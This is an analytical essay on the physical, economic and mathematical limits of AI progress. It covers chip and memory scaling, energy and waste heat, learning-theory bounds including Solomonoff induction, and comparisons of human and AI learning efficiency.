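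His point about memory is right in direction but overstated. He writes that the difficulty of moving data grows with the square of distance. This is true of the delay in a simple wire, but the energy grows only in proportion to length. The hardware of 2026 also shows memory falling behind computing speed more slowly than he describes. By Nvidia's figures, peak speed rose about 18-fold from the H100's eight-bit operations to Rubin's four-bit ones. Memory bandwidth rose 6.6-fold, but because the numbers are half as long, memory delivers about 13 times as many of them per second.

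Dettmers's argument about GPUs is better supported than headline figures suggest. He says that performance per cost peaked around 2018 and that later gains came from one-time improvements, such as circuits for multiplying matrices, stacked memory and the moves to 16, 8 and 4 bits. The flat 16-bit efficiency of the newest chips fits this account. Formats also cannot go much below four bits, and he expects further format changes only to trade memory against speed. But Nvidia designed these chips around four-bit work, so their 16-bit results are weak evidence about what is possible. The CMOS estimate leaves room for improvement by a factor of more than 100 without any change of technology. Dettmers gives no competing estimate of the ceiling, and his argument concerns only recent progress and the difficulty of the next steps.

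The premise about exponential costs has good support. In the 2020 results that Asterisk cites, ten times more computation lowered a language model's prediction error by about 11 per cent. At that rate, halving the error would take a million times more computation. Dettmers argues that exponentially better GPUs used to offset the cost of the extra computation, and that developers now have to pay it themselves.

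Even if he is right, the slowdown may not be large at first. Without the hardware factor in Genewein and colleagues' estimate, effective compute would still grow 7.5-fold a year, or 0.88 orders of magnitude instead of 1.05. Spending is the bigger constraint, because it can't multiply by 2.5 every year for long. If it stopped growing too, better algorithms would still add 0.48 orders of magnitude a year.

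Dettmers doubts that algorithms can fill the gap. He considers the transformer, the design behind most language models, close to physically optimal, and he expects new ideas in a crowded field to overlap with old ones. Yet he says in the same essay that the small Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai reached frontier performance without many resources. His own work on coding agents is also evidence against his view. He raised a small model's score on a test of fixing software bugs from 0 to 24 per cent, at first by correcting misspelt function names and missing tags in its commands. He could fairly answer that this helped the model catch up with existing systems but did not extend the frontier.

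It is too early to judge Dettmers's two-year forecast about scaling, which runs to the end of 2027. The broader claim in his title depends on a demanding definition of AGI that includes physical work, and he thinks data from the physical world is too expensive for robots to learn from. A system that did every desk job would not count as AGI, so someone could accept his conclusion and still expect AI to transform most cognitive work.

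Dan Fu of Together AI published a direct reply, *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), large training runs often reach only about 20 per cent of their chips' peak speed, and systems that answer users' requests often stay below 10 per cent. Training with four-bit numbers could bring further gains. The models of the time had been trained on older hardware, so they did not yet reflect the effect of the newest clusters.

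Fu's figures show real but limited room for improvement. Going from 20 to 50 per cent of peak speed would multiply useful training computation by 2.5, and switching from eight-bit to four-bit training could double it again, for a fivefold gain in total. Even the tenfold gain that Together AI hopes for would cover less than two years of growth at the 3.75-fold yearly rate of hardware and spending combined. Low utilisation also partly confirms Dettmers's diagnosis, because chips often sit idle while they wait for data. Much of the disagreement between Dettmers and Fu is about whether software can keep chips busy. They debated this in *The End of GPU Scaling?* (The MAD Podcast, January 2026), where Dettmers again stressed memory movement and Fu stressed unused performance.

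### Power for more chips

If chips stop improving, developers can still build more of them. Forethought estimates how far this could go in terms of energy:

1. AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, and this share could perhaps grow 100-fold, to between 10 and 30 per cent.
2. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy that the economy captures about 3,000-fold.
3. Solar power in space could add another factor of a billion, up to the whole output of the Sun.

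The steps on Earth multiply to 300,000, or about 5 OOMs, and space would add 9 more.

More recent figures reduce the factor of 100. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) reports that AI used 53 to 76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in the United States in 2024, and cites projections of 165 to 326 TWh for 2028. It also estimates that the country hosts 50 to 60 per cent of the world's AI computing. That implies AI used roughly 120 TWh worldwide in 2024, or 0.4 per cent of the world's total of about 30,000 TWh. Growth to 20 per cent, the middle of Forethought's range, would then be a factor of 50. By 2028 AI's share could be around 1.4 per cent, which would leave a factor of about 15.

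This correction is small against a total of 5 OOMs, but it matters much more for a ten-year forecast, because AI developers can draw on existing electricity before the rest of that total. AI uses a larger share of electricity in the United States than in the world as a whole. On the high projection, the US share would reach 7.2 per cent in 2028, and a further fourfold increase would bring it to about 30 per cent.

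Litowitz and colleagues think that energy was not the binding constraint in 2024. They calculate that, at 1.8 joules per token (word fragment), the electricity consumed by AI systems in the United States could have produced 44,500 tokens per day for each person in the world, while people used only about 125 each. But the difference can't be spare energy, because AI systems consumed all of that electricity. More likely, the count of tokens used was too low, the real energy per token was much higher, or other uses such as training took a large share.

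The factor of 3,000 is closer to a hard limit than to an effective one, because it corresponds to capturing roughly all the sunlight that reaches the ground. Covering all land with panels that convert 20 per cent of the light would capture only about 6 per cent of that, for a factor of less than 200. Better panels or panels at sea would raise this, but an effective limit on Earth is probably at least ten times lower than Forethought's figure.

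### Waste heat

Almost all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue that if computation keeps growing exponentially, this heat will become the main bottleneck in the coming decades, ahead of data or capital. They write that fossil fuels and nuclear fission add heat to the Earth, while solar and wind power redirect heat that the Sun supplies anyway.

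Zhu and Zhu also hope that AI could reduce other waste. Finding better routes for 40,000 large ships, for example, would use far less energy than it saved in fuel. But such savings can't exceed the energy that people now waste, and in their model AI's growing demand for energy eventually exceeds the savings. They favour putting the energy that AI saves back into computing while keeping total heat at or below today's level. In the longer run, they favour moving data centres into space. Cooling is hard there, because a machine in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiation. At 27 °C, a flat radiator that emits from both sides needs an area of about one square kilometre to shed a gigawatt of heat.

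They don't estimate how much heat the Earth can tolerate, and their claim that its heat outlet is already near maximum capacity is misleading. A warmer planet radiates more heat, so the outlet has no fixed capacity. The limit is the temperature that people and ecosystems can tolerate. Doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide traps a little under 4 watts per square metre and warms the Earth by about 3 °C in the long run, or roughly 0.8 °C for each watt per square metre. An extra 10¹⁵ watts of heat, some 50 times humanity's present energy use, comes to 2 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface and would cause about 1.5 °C of warming.

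AI used an average of around 14 gigawatts in 2024, by the estimate above. That would reach 10¹⁵ watts in the 2050s if it doubled every two years, or in the 2070s if it doubled every three. Zhu and Zhu's "coming decades" therefore follows from their assumption, but AI would need many times the power that the world's whole energy system supplies today.

Whether captured sunlight avoids this limit depends on what the panels cover. A panel turns some light into electricity, which becomes heat in the data centre, and the rest of the light it absorbs becomes heat on the spot. The ground underneath would have absorbed light as well. If the ground reflects a share g of the sunlight, the panel a share p, and the panel converts a share η into electricity, the additional heat per joule of electricity is

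(g − p)/η.

Suppose a panel reflects 10 per cent of the sunlight that hits it and converts 20 per cent to electricity. These are round numbers for illustration. The formula leaves out the atmosphere's effect on reflected light.

| Source of one joule of electricity | Heat added to the Earth |
|---|---|
| Nuclear plant with an efficiency of one third | 3 J |
| Panel on bright sand that reflects 35 per cent | 1.25 J |
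| Panel on ground that reflects 10 per cent | none |
| Panel on dark water that reflects 5 per cent | −0.25 J |

Computing on sunlight usually heats the Earth less than computing on added energy, and on dark surfaces it adds no heat. Zhu and Zhu's description of solar power as "thermodynamically safe" is too generous for deserts, where it may be easiest to build on a large scale. Sunlight that satellites collect and beam down counts as added energy, because it would otherwise have missed the Earth.

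If chip production on Earth reached Forethought's limit, AI would use 1 to 3 × 10¹⁵ watts. The added heat would warm the Earth by about 1.5 to 5 °C, so waste heat could stop growth before the energy supply does.

### The argument from 10⁴⁰ operations a year

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, think it very unlikely that physical limits will prevent AI from raising economic growth above 30 per cent a year this century. About 10⁴⁰ FLOP a year looks feasible on Earth, judging by fundamental physics alone. If running the equivalent of one human brain takes 10²³ FLOP a year, this would be enough for 10¹⁷ virtual workers, or ten million times the world's population.

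The figure depends on technology far beyond CMOS, as a comparison of different chips and power supplies makes clear:

| Operations per joule | Power | Operations a year | Brain equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁹ (Forethought's Landauer estimate) | 10¹³ W | 10⁴⁰ | 10¹⁷ |
| 4.7 × 10¹⁵ (CMOS ceiling) | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ W (Erdil and Besiroglu's figure for sunlight) | 6.5 × 10³⁹ | 6.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| 4.7 × 10¹⁵ (CMOS ceiling) | 10¹⁵ W | 1.5 × 10³⁸ | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |
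| 9 × 10¹² (B200, four-bit) | 7 × 10¹¹ W (a fifth of today's electricity) | 2 × 10³² | 2 × 10⁹ |

The best CMOS chips would fall short of 10⁴⁰ even if they used all the sunlight in the table. But the conclusion hardly depends on reaching that number. Cutting their computation by a factor of 70 to limit warming would still leave nearly 200,000 brain equivalents for every person alive.

This answers the claim that physics will stop AI this century, but not Dettmers's objection that engineers can't get much closer to the physical limits at a price anyone will pay. Erdil and Besiroglu distinguish fundamental limits from "limitations of our engineering capabilities", and their argument concerns only the fundamental limits. Elsewhere they discuss shortages of energy, land and capital. Energy use could grow about 1,000-fold and built-up land about 100-fold, and they judge it unlikely, though less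 clearly so, that such shortages would prevent explosive growth.

The last row of the table is a better reply to the engineering objection because it assumes no improvement in chips. A fifth of today's electricity could power chips with the raw computation of about two billion brains, or perhaps one billion at realistic utilisation. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all existing hardware was equivalent to 100 million brains at most. Someone would have to build and pay for the additional chips, and the brain figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. More importantly, the comparison assumes that software gets as much out of each operation as a brain does, which better chips or a larger power supply can't guarantee.

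## Mathematical limits on learning from data

Better chips let an AI system do more with its data, but they can't supply facts missing from the data. Learning theory, the mathematics of inference from examples, describes limits that hold for every algorithm on any hardware.

### How many examples a learner needs

Suppose a program has to learn which emails are spam. It has a finite set H of candidate rules, or *hypotheses*, and one of them is right. It sees a random sample of correctly labelled emails and picks any rule that fits them all. For the program to be at least 1 − d sure that its rule misjudges no more than a fraction e of future emails,

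m = (1/e)(ln|H| + ln(1/d))

examples are enough, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. The proof is short. A rule that misjudges more than a fraction e of emails fits one random example with a probability below 1 − e. It fits m examples with a probability below (1 − e)ᵐ, which is less than exp(−em). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that even one of them fits the whole sample is below |H| exp(−em). Setting this equal to d and solving for m gives the formula.

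With 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses and e = d = 0.01, ln|H| is 69.3 and ln(1/d) is 4.6, so about 7,400 examples are enough. Nobody could list that many hypotheses, yet doubling their number would add only 69 examples. Demanding more accuracy adds far more, because halving e doubles m. If the labels are noisy and no hypothesis fits perfectly, e is squared in the formula. About 370,000 examples are then enough to measure the error rate of every hypothesis to within one percentage point.

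The formula does not show whether a better algorithm could manage with less data, but lower bounds do. Let H contain every possible way to answer yes or no in 100 different cases. Suppose one case makes up 96 per cent of all examples, and the other 99 share the remaining 4 per cent equally. If coin flips decide the right answers, a learner can only guess in a case it has never seen, and it will be wrong half the time. To reduce its overall error to 1 per cent, it must see about half of the rare cases, which takes about 1,700 examples. Even the best algorithm therefore needs between 1,700 and 7,400 examples for this H.

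Other sets of the same size need less data. If each of the 2¹⁰⁰ rules is a cut-off on a single scale, such as the blood pressure above which a doctor prescribes a drug, about 500 examples are enough. Less data is needed because the set has a smaller *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that the rules in H can label in every possible way. The VC dimension is 100 in the first example and 1 in the second. In the worst case, the number of examples a learner needs grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension divided by e.

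The worst-case data requirement set by a model's VC dimension is a hard limit, but it is of little use to forecasters. Large neural networks can fit even random labels, so their VC dimension is enormous, yet they learn real tasks from far less data than the worst case would require. People learn language with even less data than these networks need.

### No free lunch

All these results assume that H contains the right rule, or at least a rule close to it. The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, makes no such assumption. It shows that, averaged equally over all possible rules, every learner does equally well on cases it hasn't seen. For yes-or-no questions, the average accuracy is 50 per cent, because for every rule under which a learner gets an unseen case right, another rule fits the same data but gives the opposite answer in that case.

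The theorem implies that data alone are never enough, and that a learner has to treat some patterns as more likely than others. It doesn't imply that all learners do equally well in practice, or that a general-purpose learner is impossible. An example from *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) helps show that weighting all rules equally is itself a strong assumption. Someone draws balls from an urn that holds black and white balls in an unknown proportion, putting each ball back. They could start from either of two assumptions that look unbiased. If they treat every possible sequence of 1,000 draws as equally likely, they can't learn anything from earlier draws, and after 999 black balls in a row the chance of another is still one half. If they instead treat every proportion of black balls as equally likely, they can learn from the draws, and the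 chance of another black ball rises to 1,000/1,001.

The equal average in the theorem is like the first starting point. Nearly all the rules in that average have no pattern, since fewer than one in 1,000 bit strings has a description more than 10 bits shorter than itself. Raye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, infers from this kind of count that subjects such as history, turbulence and ecology mostly resist compression into formulas. The count is right, but it covers all possible strings, and the world may produce very unusual ones. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that some image-compression programs work well on natural scenery because it is full of repeated structure.

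### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to learn from data that assumes little more than that the world follows some computable rule. It works as follows:

1. Write everything observed so far as a string of bits.
2. Treat every possible program for a universal computer, one that can run any program, as a hypothesis about where the string comes from.
3. Give a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so that each extra bit halves its weight. This is also the chance of producing the program by flipping a coin for each bit.
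4. Discard every program whose output contradicts the observations.
5. Predict the next bit by a weighted vote of the remaining programs.

A watch that shows one o'clock might be right, or it might be two hours slow. Both hypotheses fit the reading, so neither is ruled out. But a program for a slow watch also has to specify the delay, so it is longer and gets less weight.

The method's total error has a simple limit. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment's output (its *Kolmogorov complexity*), and count as error the probability that the predictor gives to the wrong bit at each step. If the environment is deterministic, the errors over all time add up to at most

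K ln 2.

The proof tracks the total weight of the remaining programs, which starts at no more than 1. Each time the predictor gives the correct next bit a probability p, this weight shrinks by a factor of p. It never falls below 2⁻ᴷ, because the right program is never ruled out. The product of all the p's is therefore at least 2⁻ᴷ, so the sum of −ln p is at most K ln 2. Each error, 1 − p, is no larger than −ln p, so the errors also sum to at most K ln 2.

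For a 1,000-bit environment, the total is at most 693. A predictor that always chose the more likely bit would make at most 1,000 mistakes, because each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight. The limit doesn't determine when the mistakes happen. An environment might produce a million zeros before it switches to ones, and the predictor would probably fail to predict the switch.

In general, the limit is ln(1/w), where w is the right hypothesis's starting weight. If all hypotheses start with equal weight, this is ln|H|, the same quantity that appears in the formula for finite sets.

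In a random environment, even someone who knows the true probabilities makes mistakes, so the limit applies to the gap between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones. According to *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, the expected squares of these gaps add up to at most half of K ln 2, or 347 for a 1,000-bit environment. A gap of ten percentage points has a square of 0.01, so it could persist for at most about 35,000 predictions.

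AIXI, the ideal agent, extends the method from prediction to action. For each possible action, it works out the future rewards that every surviving hypothesis predicts, weights them by the hypothesis's simplicity, and chooses the action with the highest expected total. It needs no separate rule for exploring, because an action that would probably reveal something useful, such as opening a door, already has a high expected reward.

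### Best on average

Solomonoff induction is the most data-efficient learner in the same averaged sense that AIXI is the best agent. Genewein and colleagues explain that no method has a lower total prediction error on that average. This is true almost by definition, because a weighted vote is the best way to predict for anyone whose beliefs match the weights.

In any single environment, another learner may do better than Solomonoff induction. For example, a program with the digits of π built in predicts them without error, while Solomonoff induction must first identify the sequence from data. An AI system only has to work in our world, and built-in knowledge of that world could let it learn from less new data than Solomonoff induction requires. The theorem therefore sets no minimum on how much new data such a system needs.

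The limit also depends on the choice of universal computer. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that on some computers the shortest program for ten zeros followed by ones is shorter than the shortest program for endless zeros. After ten zeros, a predictor based on such a computer may well expect a one. The usual reply is that predictors based on different computers converge as data accumulate, because any universal computer can imitate any other using an interpreter program of fixed length. But the interpreter's length counts towards K, so if it takes 10,000 bits, the limit for a 1,000-bit environment could rise from 693 to about 7,600.

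Rathmanner and Hutter answer that "natural" computers need only short interpreters for one another, though they admit that "natural" has no rigorous definition. Neth adds that the exact method converges but is not computable, and that its computable approximations don't always converge. These problems undermine Solomonoff induction as a neutral standard for science. They do less damage to the idea of a limit, but the limit is no longer a single number. An interpreter's few thousand bits hardly matter over a long stream of data, but they can decide the prediction when there is very little data.

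### Why nobody can reach the limit

Step 4 makes the method incomputable. A program that has produced nothing for a billion steps may still print the observed string later, and no general procedure can determine whether it will. One can run all programs for longer and longer and add up the weights of those that have produced the string so far. The sum rises towards the right value, but nobody can compute the remaining gap.

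Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, call a quantity *limit computable* if some program produces a series of answers that converge on its value. One can stop the program at any time and take the current answer, without knowing whether it is close yet. Solomonoff's predictions are limit computable, but AIXI in its standard form isn't. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and no such program can reliably detect a tie. Leike and Hutter show that an agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best is limit computable, provided it also calculates long-run value differently from standard AIXI.

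Real systems can thus approach the ideal predictor, but blind search leaves them very far from it. Even at one operation per program, the 10⁴⁰ operations that might be feasible on Earth each year would only be enough to try every program of up to about 130 bits, so real learners have to search selectively. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model to predict internet text can be seen as a practical approximation of the ideal predictor.

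### The floor under prediction error

Such models have a floor of their own. Researchers measure a language model's *loss*, the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Loss falls with the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D, roughly as

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ.

The last two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, leaving the constant E, the *irreducible loss*. DeepMind's 2022 fit for its Chinchilla model put E at 1.69, which corresponds to a typical probability of 18 per cent for the right token. For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94, which is 0.25 above E. A 2024 reanalysis by Epoch AI put E at 1.82 and Chinchilla's loss about 0.16 above it.

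Some loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. If a story reports the result of a fair coin flip, no model can get its average loss on that word below ln 2, or about 0.69. E is only an estimate of this unavoidable loss. It is extrapolated from models of one type, so it may include weaknesses that those models share. It also depends on the information given to the model, because a model can predict a text better with input that identifies the author.

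A minimum prediction error doesn't limit how useful a model can be either. Suppose a 1,000-token solution to a hard problem ends in yes or no. A model that goes from giving the correct answer a 50% probability to giving it nearly 100% lowers its average loss per token by only 0.0007, so a gap of 0.25 leaves room for large gains in ability. Many tasks also don't require predicting the unpredictable part. Backgammon players can't predict the dice, but experts still beat beginners. Chess programs that learn by playing themselves don't need to predict human moves.

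### What observation can't settle

A learner can also predict perfectly and still not know what would happen if it intervened. Suppose that two lights, A and B, are each on half of the time and match 80 per cent of the time. A might control B, which copies it 80 per cent of the time, or B might control A in the same way. A hidden switch might also control both, with each light copying it about 89 per cent of the time. All three arrangements produce the same statistics, so no amount of watching can tell them apart. But if someone turns A on by hand, B will be on 80 per cent of the time in the first arrangement and 50 per cent in the other two.

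A causal structure is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would single it out. Observing the lights isn't enough to identify which one controls the other. Solomonoff induction would predict the lights as well as anyone could, but the probability it assigned to either light controlling the other would still come from its initial weights. AIXI could identify the structure by flipping a switch, if that were one of its possible actions.

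Some causal structures can be identified without experiments. If burglaries and earthquakes are independent and both set off an alarm, they become correlated when one looks only at times when the alarm rang. One can infer from this pattern that both cause the alarm. Where experiments are necessary, a few may be enough. Frederick Eberhardt, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines proved in 2005 that log₂N + 1 experiments can determine the causal relations among N variables, or about 11 for a thousand variables. The proof assumes that there are no hidden causes or feedback loops, that each experiment can randomise any number of variables at once, and that each collects enough data.

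Raye argues that a superintelligence in a sealed room with all the data humanity has ever collected would still reach a limit on what it could learn without intervening in the world. This is right in principle, but those data include the results of a great many experiments, so the limit may be quite high.

Records of other people's decisions can still mislead. Genewein and colleagues note that observing decisions from outside may not provide the causal information needed to learn to make them. For example, if doctors give a drug mainly to patients who look very ill, and the records omit how ill they looked, the drug will seem to kill people. More records of the same kind wouldn't correct this.

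### Physics from a falling apple

A well-known dispute concerns the difference between what data contain and what a learner could compute from them. In *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the stars begin to flicker, sending humanity a picture of 4,194,304 bits at one bit per second. After years of work, people have two main theories about the world it shows. Ten years later a second picture arrives, and its first 128 bits are enough to favour one of them. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity "under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still favour Newton's theory.

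The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, takes this to mean that Newton's law of gravity would rank near the top after three frames, and that general relativity would already have a decent probability after one frame of an apple and one of grass. On the weakest reading, Yudkowsky's claim is trivially true, because Solomonoff induction gives every computable theory some weight before the first frame. The disagreement is about how much weight the frames would add.

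A webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels has about 7 million bits before compression, probably far more than it takes to write down the laws of physics, so the number of bits alone doesn't refute Yudkowsky. But titotal's case rests on two points that Yudkowsky acknowledges, that redundant bits carry no extra information and that a bit is evidence only about things it is correlated with. Once a learner has worked out from 20 frames that the apple accelerates steadily, the 21st adds almost nothing.

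Testing whether an object's acceleration is constant takes at least four frames. Two positions give only an average speed. Three give an acceleration, but some constant acceleration always fits three positions exactly, so a fourth is needed to test the fit. By contrast, *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* reprints a summary in which one or two frames are enough for principles on the order of Galileo's law of falling bodies.

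Telling theories of gravity apart is much harder. Evidence changes the odds between two theories only if they predict different observations. Near the Earth's surface, relativity changes Newton's predictions by about one part in a billion, which is a nanometre for an apple that falls one metre. If a pixel covers a millimetre, the difference is a millionth of a pixel. The frames therefore barely change the odds set by the initial weights. If general relativity takes 50 more bits to write down than Newton's theory, it starts out, and remains, about 10¹⁵ times less likely. If the computer's language makes general relativity the shorter theory instead, it starts out more likely.

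The frames don't show that masses attract each other either. titotal calculates that gravity would move two 100-gram apples, placed half a metre apart, by about the width of an atom in ten seconds. The acceleration in that calculation is about ten times too small, and the correct distance is about 1.3 nanometres. That movement is still invisible, and a gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball and a draught-proof cage to measure such a force.

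The apple might also seem to fall because the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. titotal uses this to show how many explanations fit the frames, but Einstein started from the same equivalence on his way to general relativity. His example supports Yudkowsky's view that a strong mind could think of the theory early, but it doesn't show that the frames would confirm it. titotal's pictures of an apple and of grass are computer-generated, and the software that made them includes neither theory of gravity, so no one could establish from such pictures which laws hold outside them.

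Computation is a separate obstacle, because Yudkowsky's theoretical limit assumes infinite computing power, enough to simulate every simple universe and look for matching observations. A real superintelligence would have to come up with general relativity by reasoning. That may be easier than it sounds, since Bernhard Riemann developed the geometry long before Einstein needed it. But in that case the theory comes from mathematics, and very little of it comes from observing the apple. In Yudkowsky's story, too, brilliant people needed 128 new bits to achieve what years of thought could not.

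titotal is therefore right that three frames can't establish Newton's theory or Einstein's, and more intelligence wouldn't help. Yudkowsky is right that a limit on what data can reveal may be far above what people get out of them. A real AI system would also have the results of centuries of experiments to work with, and titotal expects that, with the same information, it could work out the laws of physics much faster than people did.

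## The human brain as a yardstick for learning efficiency

Forecasters who want to know how much better AI could get at learning compare it with the human brain, the best learner that exists, because nobody can run the ideal learner. The brain learns to talk, drive and do physics within a few decades on about 20 watts, which shows that efficient learning is possible. *But won't we run out of data*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence), uses this argument to answer the worry that AI will run out of training data. It argues that people need far less data than AI systems do, so a shortage would hold developers up only until they invented more efficient methods. The argument shows that such methods are possible, but not how long they would take to invent.

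Brains also need much less energy than AI models. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) puts the difference over a lifetime at orders of magnitude, and a rough calculation supports this. A brain uses about 5 megawatt-hours in 30 years. Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 took 30.8 million chip-hours, at up to 700 watts per chip. That is up to about 21,600 megawatt-hours, or roughly 4,000 times as much.

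Energy use depends on the hardware as well as on how efficiently a system learns, so forecasters usually count operations or data instead. *Training efficiency* is capability per unit of computation, and *data efficiency* is capability per unit of data. The brain's lead over AI is much larger in data efficiency than in training efficiency.

### A lifetime of computation

The usual estimate of the computation in a human lifetime of learning is 10²⁴ FLOP. It assumes that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and that a person takes about 30 years, or 10⁹ seconds, to become a fully trained adult. Ajeya Cotra used the figure in a well-known 2020 forecast of AI timelines. According to *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, she gave it 5 per cent of the weight in her estimate of the computation that transformative AI would need.

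The figure of 10¹⁵ comes from Joseph Carlsmith's report for Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy. One of his methods is to count the signals passing between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and imitating the effect of one signal may take 1 to 100 FLOP. Multiplying these ranges together gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP over a lifetime.

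Some estimates are far higher. In an essay written before the one on AGI, Dettmers put the brain at 10²¹ FLOP per second, and *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* reports that he considered even this an underestimate. A lifetime would then take 10³⁰ FLOP. Landauer's limit allows little more than that, because 20 watts at body temperature can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. The physicist David Wolpert expects estimates based on this limit to be much too high, since a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its fibre (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020).

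Whether AI learns less efficiently than the human brain depends on the estimate of how much computation the brain performs. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On the usual estimate for the brain, that equals 20 lifetimes of brain computation, yet GPT-4 was still well short of an educated adult in many ways. On Dettmers's estimate, it equals one fifty-thousandth of a lifetime, and AI may already get more out of each operation than the brain does.

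Carlsmith also cautions that matching the brain would take more than a fast computer. The computer would need enough memory and fast access to it, and somebody would have to write software that used its hardware as well as the brain uses its own.

### A lifetime of words

The amount of language people learn from is easier to measure. Recordings of American families suggest that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. Reading for an hour a day at 250 words a minute adds another 5.5 million a year. By adulthood, a keen reader has probably heard or read 100 to 200 million words.

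Developers of the leading closed models don't publish their token counts, but Alibaba reported training its open Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. That is roughly 27 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many as a person encounters. Measured in words, humans are therefore about five orders of magnitude more data-efficient.

People also learn from what they see, but vision can't account for most of the gap. The eyes send the brain around 10 million bits per second, which adds up to nearly 4 × 10¹⁵ bits over 18 years of waking life. That is more raw data than the Qwen3 text, which comes to about 10¹⁵ bits at four bytes per token. But most of what the eyes send is redundant, just as the later frames of a falling apple add little to the earlier ones, and people blind from birth learn to speak and reason without sight.

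Researchers have tried to close the gap by training on human-scale data. In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, teams train language models on at most 10 or 100 million words. The first year's winners outperformed models trained on trillions of words, but mainly on tests of grammar and language understanding, and none could do a person's job. In the second year, the organisers found that scores rose strongly with the amount of computation used in training.

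Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues at Stanford tested this trade in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) by fixing the data at 200 million tokens and estimating how well a model could do with unlimited computation. Their best recipe repeated the data many times, penalised large parameter values about 30 times more heavily than usual, and combined the predictions of several separately trained models. Extrapolated to unlimited computation, it matched a standard recipe that had 5.17 times as much data. That closes about 0.7 of the 5 orders of magnitude.

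The brain seems to make the same trade on a much larger scale. At 10²⁴ FLOP and 150 million words over a lifetime, it uses about 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per word. The largest Qwen3 model uses 22 billion parameters for each token, and training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 1.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per word. In total, its training used about 5 times as much computation as the brain uses in a lifetime, and more than 100,000 times as many words. The brain's 40,000 times greater computation per word may explain much of its data efficiency, although much of that computation goes to seeing and moving.

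### From the brain to the limits of software

Most estimates of how far AI software could improve start from the lifetime figure. The most detailed is by Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They ask how much room will be left once AI can automate AI research. By this they mean a system that can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They first estimate the gap between this system and human learning:

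1. Training the system takes 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of what they think the largest developer could manage by 2030.
2. Each of its operations is as useful for AI research as an operation in an expert's brain. A company with 10²¹ FLOP per second could then run a million brain equivalents, or 1,000 for each of 1,000 researchers, which roughly fits the definition.
3. A person reaches the same level with 10²⁴ FLOP, so the system's training is 4 OOMs less efficient.
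4. Because both figures are uncertain, the gap could be anywhere from 2 to 6 OOMs.

The range in the last step is narrow. Even with the training run fixed at exactly 10²⁸ FLOP, Carlsmith's range for signals in the brain gives 2 to 6 orders of magnitude. If the run could also be ten times larger or smaller, the range would be 1 to 7.

Cotra had estimated a similar gap in a different way. She judged the algorithms of 2020 to be about 2.5 OOMs worse than the brain, give or take one, partly by comparing other human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. *Open Thread 422*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, relays commenter David Schneider-Joseph's objection that most of these comparisons have little to do with machine learning and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Her figure therefore adds little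 support for a gap of this size.

Davidson and Houlden then estimate how far learning could improve beyond the human level. They list seven sources of improvement:

| Source of improvement | Size | What the size rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Training for longer | 10 to 100,000 times | Measurements on language models, extrapolated to the brain |
| More relevant data | At least 3 to 10 times | Argument: experts spend at most 8 hours a day on focused learning |
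| Better data | 3 to 300 times | Guess, supported by how much good teaching helps |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times | Argument that a gain exists, guess at its size |
| Combining the best human variants | 3 to 10 times | Rough calculation from differences in IQ |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times | Guess |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times | Guess |

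The brain learns under physical constraints that AI doesn't share. Signals cross the brain slowly, and a synapse can adjust only to what happens near it, whereas AI training can adjust every parameter using the final error. The brain also can't use one set of connection strengths in several places at once, as transformers do. But nobody has measured how much these constraints reduce the brain's learning efficiency. For human variation, Davidson and Houlden estimate that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning is equivalent to a gain of about 30 IQ points. At that rate, a gain of 100 points would be equivalent to a tenfold increase in computation.

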